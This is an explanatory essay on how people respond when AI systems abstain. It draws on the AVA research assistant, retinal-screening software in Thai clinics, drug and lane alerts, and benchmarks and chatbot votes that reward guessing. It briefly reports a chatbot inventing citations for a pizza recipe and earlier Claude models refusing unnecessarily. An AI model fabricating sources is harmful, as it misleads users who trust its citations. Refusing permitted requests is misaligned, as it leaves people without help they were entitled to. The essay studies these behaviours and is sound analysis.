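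Karnatak and colleagues argue that the expansion also changed how users understood abstentions. When AVA declined about half of all questions, users thought it suited their work poorly. Once it answered most questions, they took the remaining abstentions as a sign of caution. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews, and the researchers don't compare opinions from before and after 9 July. The team also added automatic charts on 17 July and improved how AVA handled unanswered questions on 23 July, and either change could have made users more forgiving.

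### What users made of "I don't know"

Karnatak and colleagues interviewed 20 users of AVA, and most welcomed its abstentions. A lecturer in Tanzania said that AVA "does not fabricate, that's the credibility of AVA". A lawyer in Argentina said that general chatbots, unlike AVA, tend to answer even when they aren't sure. Others treated "I don't know" as a sign of a gap in the research or as a cue to reword the question.

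These users viewed abstentions much more favorably than the participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, who rated unexplained ones barely above the minimum. AVA's users had chosen the tool for evidence they could cite, and an invented figure could have damaged their work. AVA also gave a reason and a suggestion when it abstained. But these users had volunteered to be interviewed by the team developing and evaluating AVA, and anyone who had quit for good after two abstentions was unlikely to volunteer.

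Two of the 20 saw the abstentions as a limitation of the system, including the man who said he would switch to Google if they continued. But he used different tools for different jobs and thought AVA picked up the nuances of data a little better than the others. He objected to repeated abstentions, so a lower rate might have been enough to keep him.

Other complaints were about tone. One user found "I don't know" rude and wanted AVA to reply with a question such as "do you mean?" The lecturer in Tanzania suggested "I am still learning about this", followed by an offer of other help. That is friendlier but less accurate, because it implies that AVA will know the answer later, when there may be no report that covers the topic.

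A researcher in Uganda described AVA as "a person of few words" and took its abstentions as encouragement to think for herself. The checking model withholds drafts because they lack support, not to encourage independent thinking. Her misreading was probably harmless, but it shows that users can approve of an abstention without understanding it.

### Did abstentions drive people away?

Of AVA's users, 73.4% had only one session. Some may have left because AVA couldn't answer their questions, and others because they had found what they needed or only wanted to try it. Karnatak and colleagues consider the return rate comparable to or better than the norm for productivity apps.

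They wanted to learn which behaviours in the first session distinguished people who came back from those who didn't. But they report comparing the two groups only on region, employer and experience with AI, where the groups were similar. Neither the main results nor the appendices link abstentions to return visits.

The researchers could probably answer much of this question from their logs, which record the time, text and session of each query, because they could tell when AVA had abstained. They could compare how often sessions ended right after an abstention with how often they ended right after an answer. They could also compare the return rates of people who first tried AVA shortly before and shortly after the library grew, if everyone had the same number of days to return.

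In the survey at the end of the trial, 24% of respondents who had used AVA had also used another AI service in the past week, compared with 80% of those still waiting for access. AVA had abstained on about half of all questions for most of the trial, so frequent abstention evidently didn't send most of these respondents to other chatbots. But people who had given up on AVA were probably less likely to answer the survey, and the 24% doesn't include anyone who switched to ordinary web search. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which people described routinely using ChatGPT for ideas and AVA for evidence.

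People who switch may end up with a less careful tool. Karnatak and colleagues gave AVA and two competitors the same 300 reports and 92 questions, some of which couldn't be answered from the reports. AVA abstained on 11 questions, including all those outside the reports' scope. Google's NotebookLM abstained on about 3%. Perplexity, with its web search turned off, answered everything. When the researchers asked for a pizza recipe based on the policy files, Perplexity supplied one with invented citations to World Bank documents. AVA's own team ran this test, and users would normally have Perplexity's web search turned on.

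### Did AVA save time?

The trial was partly randomised. Karnatak and colleagues assigned 2,212 people to immediate access and 552 to a waiting list, then asked both groups how much time AI tools of any kind had saved them in the past week. People with access reported saving 0.6 to 0.8 hours less than people on the waiting list, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That result is weak evidence about AVA's value. Only 11% of people with access completed the final survey, compared with 22% of those on the waiting list, so the two groups of respondents may no longer have been comparable. People on the waiting list could also use other AI tools. The survey went out on 21 July, 12 days after the library grew, so the answers mostly reflect a period when AVA often abstained. Even so, 82% of the 118 users who rated AVA in this survey found its answers accurate and trustworthy, and 89%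 would recommend it.

The paper's abstract associates sustained use with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved weekly. These figures match the gap in the final survey between people who returned to AVA and people who used it only once. Both groups reported saving less time than they had before the trial, but the drop was smaller among those who returned. People who found AVA useful would return more often, so the gap doesn't show that using it saved them time.

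### Rejected eye scans in Thai clinics

An abstention in medical screening can take up a day of a patient's time, compared with a few minutes for an AVA user. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying out Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They observed and interviewed the nurses who used it.

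Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to 10 weeks to return a result. Google's software could return one in less than 10 minutes.

The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a certain standard. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could achieve.

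Nurses sometimes tried to retake or edit a rejected image. Retaking it is a reasonable fallback, because a sharper photograph gives the software better evidence. Editing is closer to forcing a guess, because it adds no information about the eye. If the edited image passes the quality check, the software may give a result that the original photograph doesn't justify. MIT Technology Review reports that these efforts sometimes wasted time, but not how common they were.

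Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or didn't have a car. Under the old process, a specialist looked at the photograph before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. The new system was faster, but patients whose images it rejected could have to make a trip that the old process would have spared them.

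The nurses were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected scan showed no disease. Beede and colleagues reported that most felt able to tell whether retinopathy was present, though not how severe it was. Some had hoped the software would confirm their readings to doctors who dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one said. A rejection gave them nothing to show a doctor, and the patient had to travel regardless of the nurse's opinion.

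Older figures from Scottish screening without AI suggest that nurses who expected a healthy eye would often have been right. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012) covers 3,567 people whose first screening produced unreadable images. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% still had unreadable images. About one in seven of those who got a result therefore had retinopathy, and treating their unreadable scans as clear would have sent them home without treatment or a warning.

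After the study, Google's team began working with clinic staff on alternatives, such as training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

### How often retinal software gives no result

Software that does this job is now in routine use. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI to win US approval, in 2018, and its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. "Autonomous" means that the software interprets the images without a doctor reviewing them on the spot, so the clinic may have nobody who can read an image that the software can't.

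The share of unreadable images varies widely in recent field studies. The table's Liberia figures come from *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), and its China figures come from *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (2026). The two Indian rows come from *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), which evaluated Google's software, and *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), which evaluated another system.

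| Screening | What the researchers counted | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | Images | 26.7% |
| India, Google's software | Patients, one image each | 20.9% for the AI, 13.1% for human graders |
| India, another system | Eyes | Under 1% for the AI, 7.3% for human graders |
| China | Eyes | 3.0% |

Google's software rejected about the same share of images in India as it had in Thailand. It rejected 947 images, but human graders found only 596 unreadable, so the graders must have been able to read at least 351 (37%) of the rejected images. If someone had looked at the rejected images before referring the patients, at least that many people would have received a result without another visit for a new image.

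The other Indian system had the opposite problem. Human graders could not read 50 of the 686 eyes, but the software rejected only four of those and gave results for the other 46. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the view of the retina, and the software accepted all 21. No human grader could confirm its results for the 46 eyes from the photographs. A clinic manager who looked only at the rejection rate would still prefer this system, because it causes almost no extra journeys.

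Some software has no way to abstain. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) describes DAIRET, a system that labels every examination either "suspected" or "not suspected". It mostly labelled poor images "suspected". Patients with such images still get a further check, which is safer than assuming they are healthy. But they may worry about a disease without real evidence that they have it, and their doctor can't tell from the label whether the system detected signs of disease or the photograph was blurred. DAIRET flagged 25.8% of patients, while an ophthalmologist found retinopathy in 17.6%.

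Published rates also depend on whom the researchers leave out. In Liberia, they excluded 232 of the 1,589 participants because their eye conditions prevented good photographs. Of those who remained, 11.7% had no readable image of either eye. In China, 5.4% of the patients did not complete the required photographs, and the 3.0% in the table doesn't include them. A later Thai study of AI screening at nine clinics, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, excluded people if staff couldn't photograph both eyes. A clinic can't turn these patients away as easily, so it should expect more of its patients to leave without a result than such studies suggest.

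Drops that widen the pupil can make images of some eyes readable. In a telemedicine programme in Pennsylvania, 10.5% of examinations had an unreadable image of at least one eye, and the programme recently introduced the drops and trained its staff to use them. However, *Comprehensive insights into a decade-long journey* (2024) warns that cataracts and nerve damage from diabetes can prevent a good image even with drops. Repeated attempts on such patients would only delay the referral.

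### Whether patients go to the next appointment

A referral helps only if the patient attends the appointment. There is little evidence on what happens after an image is found to be unreadable, according to *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh* (2024). The clearest figures come from screening in which ophthalmologists read the images.

Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, analysed 3,121 examinations from 2017 to 2019 after which patients were advised to see an eye specialist. The patients came from 75 primary care clinics in Pennsylvania. Of those whose images were unreadable or missing, 28.2% had an eye appointment within six months, compared with 33.0% of those whose readable images showed a possible problem. The difference was just short of statistical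 significance. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could miss visits to eye doctors outside the health system.

Patients may be more likely to attend when they have a definite reason. In the same data, 46.8% of those with severe retinopathy went to an appointment. But severity no longer predicted attendance once Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as how soon someone contacted the patient. Across all patients, contact within 30 days was associated with better attendance. The association was similar after unreadable images, but with only 400 such examinations in the analysis, it was not statistically significant.

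The studies of AI screening don't separate out patients without a result as clearly. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) followed older people in Punjab whom the software had referred because of either signs of disease or unreadable images. When the researchers telephoned a month later, only 23 of the 159 people (14.5%) had followed up on the referral. The screening took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and people also cited cost, travel and limited knowledge of the disease.

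Attendance was much better in a trial of autonomous screening for young people with diabetes, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024). Of the 25 participants in whom the AI detected disease, 16 (64%) saw an eye doctor within six months. But they received extra help with the referral, and the figure excludes anyone whose images were unreadable.

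If software rejects images from 21 of every 100 patients, as Google's did in India, and 28% of those patients attend a follow-up, as in Pennsylvania, about 15 of the 100 will still have no result six months later. This estimate is rough because the two populations differ, but it suggests that in screening, people may more often respond to an abstention by not following up than by overriding it.

### The missing logs

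Attendance records are useful because they capture what people did, but they don't show how many patients had their eyes tested elsewhere or how often a nurse edited an image until the software accepted it. Developers rarely publish logs of what users do right after an abstention. Karnatak and colleagues don't report how many questions AVA users reworded or how many sessions they abandoned, and their evidence that people switched tools after an abstention comes entirely from interviews.

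We learn even less from these deployments about whether people would turn abstention off, because the developers controlled the thresholds. Staff who work with alarms have often had a setting they could change, but neither AVA's users nor the Thai nurses are reported to have had one. AVA's users could complain or leave, and the nurses could retake the photograph.

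## What ignored and disabled alarms can teach

People were ignoring and disabling alarms long before they had chatbots that abstain. In 1988, the psychologist Robert Sorkin published a short paper called *Why are people turning off our alarms?* In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three main ways that people's dealings with automation go wrong. Misuse means relying on it too much, as the lawyers did when they filed cases that ChatGPT had invented. Disuse means neglecting it, as when someone silences an alarm or gives up on a research assistant that often abstains. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a task without considering how this will affect people's performance.

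Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They say false alarms often occur because designers ignore how rare the danger is when they set the threshold. Alarms differ from abstentions in several ways, so the evidence from alarms applies by analogy. But researchers have recorded how people responded to more than a million alerts in everyday work, and nobody seems to have done the same for abstentions.

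### Why an accurate alarm can be mostly false

Suppose an alarm detects 99% of real dangers and goes off in 1% of safe cases. The share of alarms that are true is *bh*/(*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of cases that are dangerous, *h* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. The table applies this formula to 100,000 cases.

| Dangerous cases | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
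|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The alarm is equally good in all three rows. When danger is rare, safe cases are so numerous that even 1% of them outnumber the real dangers. Designers who want to miss nothing make this worse by lowering the threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites earlier work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low.

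The same arithmetic applies to abstention, where the danger is a wrong answer. Suppose a system withholds 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If it would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, it abstains 380 times, and 60 of those abstentions (16%) are false, meaning that the withheld answer was right. If a better model with the same withholding rates would get only 50 wrong, it abstains 135 times, and 95 of those abstentions (70%) are false. So a model that becomes more accurate, but no better at recognising its own errors, will abstain less often, but a larger share of its abstentions will be false.

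### Drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, hospital software may display an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert by dismissing it and continuing. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of these alerts, with rates from 55% to 96% in individual studies. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%.

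Many overrides are sensible. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons the doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did what they wrote, more than half of these overrides followed the software's advice. The studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed put the share of inappropriate overrides anywhere from 3% to over 90%.

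People often blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", but Ray, Wilson and colleagues found an operational definition of it in only one of 22 systematic reviews (*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, 2026). They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This would also be a good test for an abstaining AI, since a raw count of overrides includes justified ones.

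The best evidence on what drives overrides comes from primary care rather than hospitals. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and under 1% of the drug alerts. They were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference.

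About a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already seen the same alert for the same patient that year. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of repeats when they had overridden the alert the first time, and 58% when they had accepted it.

Ancker and colleagues also checked whether clinicians stop responding to an alert as they get used to it. They followed six new reminders, and responses peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. The study was observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways, and the researchers couldn't judge whether each alert was useful. But the pattern suggests that people tire more of repeated information than of alerts themselves.

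Clinicians accepted a more specific kind of alert much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes could affect how they process a common type of painkiller. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. When the patient had already taken such a drug, clinicians accepted only 40%. For all other patients, the counts imply an acceptance rate of 96%. Presumably, clinicians had reason to doubt the warning if a patient had already taken the drug without trouble, while for other patients it was new information.

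### Lane warnings

Drivers can turn a warning off for good, while doctors can usually dismiss only the current alert. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, inspects the settings of cars brought to dealerships for service. Its *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that only 51% of 983 vehicles had their lane systems switched on, compared with at least 90% for other types of crash avoidance. Lane warnings can go off often when there is no imminent danger. Warnings that beeped were on in 46% of vehicles, and those that vibrated the seat or steering wheel were on in 54%.

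Drivers probably lost some protection by turning the warnings off. A separate IIHS analysis, *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble*, found that cars with lane departure warning had 11% fewer crashes of the relevant kinds. The researcher estimated that the reduction would have matched the larger reductions in earlier studies if drivers had always left the feature on.

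By 2024, most drivers were leaving it on. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) found lane systems active in 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles. Three things had changed since the earlier survey:

- Almost all of the cars could now steer gently back into the lane, and 76% had this function on. Warning-only systems had been the most common type before.
- Most manufacturers now used vibration or offered it as an option. The two that kept to sounds and visual alerts had much lower activation rates.
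- In just over half of the cars, drivers had to go through a settings menu to turn the system off, instead of pressing a button.

The survey can't separate these causes. If drivers kept the system on because it now helped them steer, they had come to accept it, but if they couldn't find the switch, they may have disliked it as much as ever.

The form of an alert can affect whether people leave it on. Visual speed warnings were on in 71% of vehicles, and audible ones in 14%. But IIHS notes that drivers can easily overlook a visual warning, so the form people tolerate may also be less effective. A small uncertainty label beside a chatbot's answer is easy to overlook in the same way.

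### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to alarm systems in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm goes off, and reliance is the tendency to take no action while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because a system that gives many false alarms can still be trustworthy when it is silent. Missed dangers should reduce only reliance.

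In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no help, some had an aid that announced every failure correctly, and others had one of two faulty aids. One faulty aid gave 32 false alarms but caught every failure. The other missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm.

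False alarms damaged both responses. Students whose aid gave false alarms were worse at telling real failures from normal readings than students with no aid. They also tracked the target less accurately while the aid was silent than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. This checking was unnecessary, because the gauge was always in range when their aid was silent. The aid that missed failures seemed to harm only reliance. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only about eight students. However, Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* likewise found that when the risk was high, people with a system prone to false alarms checked more often after both alarms and silence.

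For an AI that abstains, compliance would mean heeding its abstentions, and reliance would mean trusting the answers it gives. The alarm experiments therefore suggest that false abstentions might make people doubt good answers as well. Nahar and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they gave participants no feedback until the end, whereas Dixon and colleagues told students after every trial whether they had responded correctly.

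### When using the AI is too much work

Effort can also lead people to stop using a system that has no alarms and never abstains. Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) studied diagnostic radiologists using AI tools in three hospital departments. According to Wolczynski and colleagues' summary, radiologists in two of the departments found it so burdensome to engage with the AI's results that they stopped considering them in their final judgements. They didn't need to turn the tool off, because they could read the scans without it.

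This sometimes favours abstention. The radiologists were burdened by results they had to reconcile with their own reading, and an AI that abstained when it had little to add would give them fewer such results. Self-rated experts in the personal finance experiment seemed to benefit similarly. For people who can do the job themselves, an AI that comments on every case may resemble an oversensitive alarm more than an abstaining AI does.

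### How far the analogy holds

The override rates of 80% to 90% for drug alerts can't be used to predict how often people will override abstentions. An alarm interrupts work that someone is already doing. A doctor who gets a drug alert has a prescription ready and can dismiss the alert with one click. When an AI abstains, the person doesn't get the help they asked for. Dismissing the abstention doesn't finish the task, and overriding it takes more effort, such as another query or a different tool. Doctors also override many alerts because they know something about the patient that the software doesn't, while a person who asks a chatbot a question often has no such knowledge.

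Not all of the remedies transfer either. Carmakers could move the off switch into a menu, but an AI developer can't make a rival chatbot harder to open. Making warnings very hard to override has also done harm in medicine. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews prescribing alerts and finds mostly beneficial effects, but it mentions one alert that delayed urgent treatment for four patients by making it very difficult to order two interacting drugs together. An AI that abstains without offering a fallback creates a similar barrier for someone who has no other source.

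People may also learn about false abstentions more slowly than about false alarms. A driver can usually see that a lane-departure warning was false, but someone who accepts "I don't know" never finds out whether the withheld answer was right. The people most inclined to override abstentions are therefore also the most likely to discover that a system abstains too readily, provided they check the guesses they get.

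Of the lessons from alarms, the one about low-value repetition applies best to abstentions. A user who rewords a question and gets the same "I don't know" learns as little as a doctor who sees last month's alert again, and has a similar reason to stop paying attention. Repetition also bothered the AVA user who threatened to switch to Google. But *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that doctors also felt fatigue when the software lacked an alert they needed and they had to hunt for the information. One complained of "six clicks to get one answer". An abstention that leaves the user to search from scratch could cause the same irritation.

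Abstentions, like alarms, also have benefits that are hard to see. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled the better trials and found that drug-interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the interactions they were meant to prevent. If the benefit is hard to detect across 43,000 patients, a single doctor is unlikely to notice it. An AI user is similarly unlikely to notice when an abstention has spared them a wrong answer.

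*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitors, mentions projects that deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience with alarms had exhausted the nurses. An organisation that receives enough complaints about an AI's abstentions could likewise turn them off, and would then lose the justified ones along with the unjustified.

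### Graded alarms

A "likelihood" alarm has more than one level, so people can tell a probable danger from a possible one. Sorkin and two colleagues proposed the idea in 1988. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three versions with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students processed orders while an automatic check examined 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. When an alert appeared, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, using only the alert.

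Each of the three versions gave 68 alerts, of which about 29 were true. The ordinary alarm showed every alert in red, so each had a 43% chance of being true. The three-stage system (green, yellow and red) split the same alerts into 16 red alarms that were 88% likely to be true and 52 yellow warnings that were 29% likely. The four-stage system split those warnings into 18 amber ones (50%) and 34 yellow ones (18%). The students knew these percentages.

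With the ordinary alarm, students acted on 38 of the 68 alerts. With the three-stage alarm, they acted on all 16 red alarms and 12 of the yellow warnings. With the four-stage alarm, they acted on all the red alarms, 12 amber warnings and one yellow. Because the students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones within a colour, we can use these counts to estimate what each system achieved.

| System | Alerts acted on | Faulty containers repaired (of 30) | Needless repairs |
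|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Three stages | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| Four stages | 29 | 20 | 9 |

Grading the alarms roughly halved needless repairs but did little to reduce missed faults, which matches what Wiczorek and colleagues found. The students lost two points for either kind of mistake, so they should have acted only on alerts that were more than 50% likely to be true. Ordinary alarms were only 43% likely to be true, so the best policy would have been to ignore them all. Ignoring such alarms was a reasonable response to a poor signal rather than complacency. The graded systems worked because people could see which alerts deserved attention.

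Wiczorek and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the four-stage result. Students treated yellow almost exactly like green, so they may have reduced four levels to two. If so, an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might have done as well.

An AI could grade its abstentions in a similar way, separating guesses that are probably wrong from those that only just miss the threshold. But about half of the faults the three-stage system detected produced yellow warnings, and students ignored three quarters of those warnings. Users would probably learn to ignore a mild abstention just as readily, so it would suit only questions where an occasional wrong answer does little harm.

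## How ratings and benchmarks push developers towards answering

A developer can turn off abstention for every user of a model, whereas an organisation that does so affects only its own staff. The developer can train the model to guess or lower the confidence threshold for answering before release. Users then never see the abstentions, so they can neither heed them nor complain about them. A developer may do this unintentionally by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or pleases the most people.

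### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. Most benchmarks report accuracy, so a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. This holds even for a random guess at someone's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

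"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI models to grade replies to real users' requests out of 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an abstention could score lower than a reply with hallucinations.

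In this account, hallucinations originate when a model first learns to predict text, not from benchmarks. The model cannot work out an obscure person's birthday from patterns in the text. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that after this stage a model will hallucinate on at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain instead, but it will then look worse to a developer who judges it by accuracy.

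*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) presents a revised version of the argument. As an example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, ran two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show how the same results would score if one or three points were deducted for each wrong answer.

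| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 | 0 |
| No answer | 2.6 | 63.2 | 100 |
| Score with a one-point penalty | −56.2 | −4.8 | 0 |
| Score with a three-point penalty | −209.8 | −46.4 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. These figures imply that only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were right, so it had missed few correct answers by abstaining.

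### Stating the penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. By Chow's rule, with no penalty for abstaining, a model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is one point for a target of 50%, three for 75% and nine for 90%. A target of zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring. A benchmark can set the same threshold by giving *t* points for an abstention and nothing for an error.

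Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but benchmarks that use them have usually not stated them in the question. Stating the penalty matters because no single level of caution suits every penalty, and a model given this information can adjust its caution to score well under each one. Kalai and colleagues also want existing benchmarks to adopt stated penalties, because leaderboards rarely include separate tests of hallucination.

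Researchers tested whether the scoring would affect a developer's choice. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows the results when the question included no information about scoring. The numbers of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Per 100 questions | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
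|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the models used their second answer to pick the better of two guesses instead of abstaining.

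Announcing a penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered. Developers would therefore have to train models to respond to penalties, as Mohamadi and colleagues did with a small penalty.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when test instructions include a penalty for wrong answers and still guess when a user asks an ordinary question. Their three categories of right, wrong and no answer also leave out hedged answers.

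Another weakness is that the case against benchmarks rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They influence what developers choose to train and release, and nobody has measured how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from those choices. Some developers already use other scores. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. This score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it rewards guessing only when a model is more than 50% confident.

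### What voters prefer

Public votes create a similar incentive. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees replies from two models and votes for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand to train a classifier that separated ethical refusals from technical ones. Technical refusals include cases where the model lacks the information or context to answer, but also cases where it lacks a capability, such as access to live data.

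| Type of reply | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win less than half the time because voters can also declare a tie. Technical refusals are closer to abstention than ethical refusals are, and voters penalised them less. But a model that gave a technical refusal still seldom beat one that answered.

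These votes don't show that people prefer a wrong answer to none, because many of the competing answers were presumably right. The prompts that models refuse also differ from those they answer normally, and the models that refused may have been worse in other ways. Better evidence on that point comes from the ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected, in which hallucinations scored well above abstentions.

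Replacing human voters with AI judges probably wouldn't help. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than people did, but found no such difference for technical refusals.

Developers have also responded to complaints about refusals. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily and presented the lower refusal rate as an improvement. Those complaints were mainly about safety refusals, but safety refusals and abstentions overlap inside models, so reducing one may have reduced the other.

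### How votes enter training

Votes can influence a model simply because its developer wants a high place on the leaderboard. Developers also train models directly on human preferences, usually in three steps:

1. People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give the preferred reply a higher score.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

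A common version of the second step assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. Suppose people choose a plausible guess over "I don't know" 80% of the time. The reward model fits these choices by scoring the guess about 1.4 points higher, and the chatbot learns to guess. The reward model has no separate data on whether the guess was true, so truth affects the score only as far as it affected people's choices.

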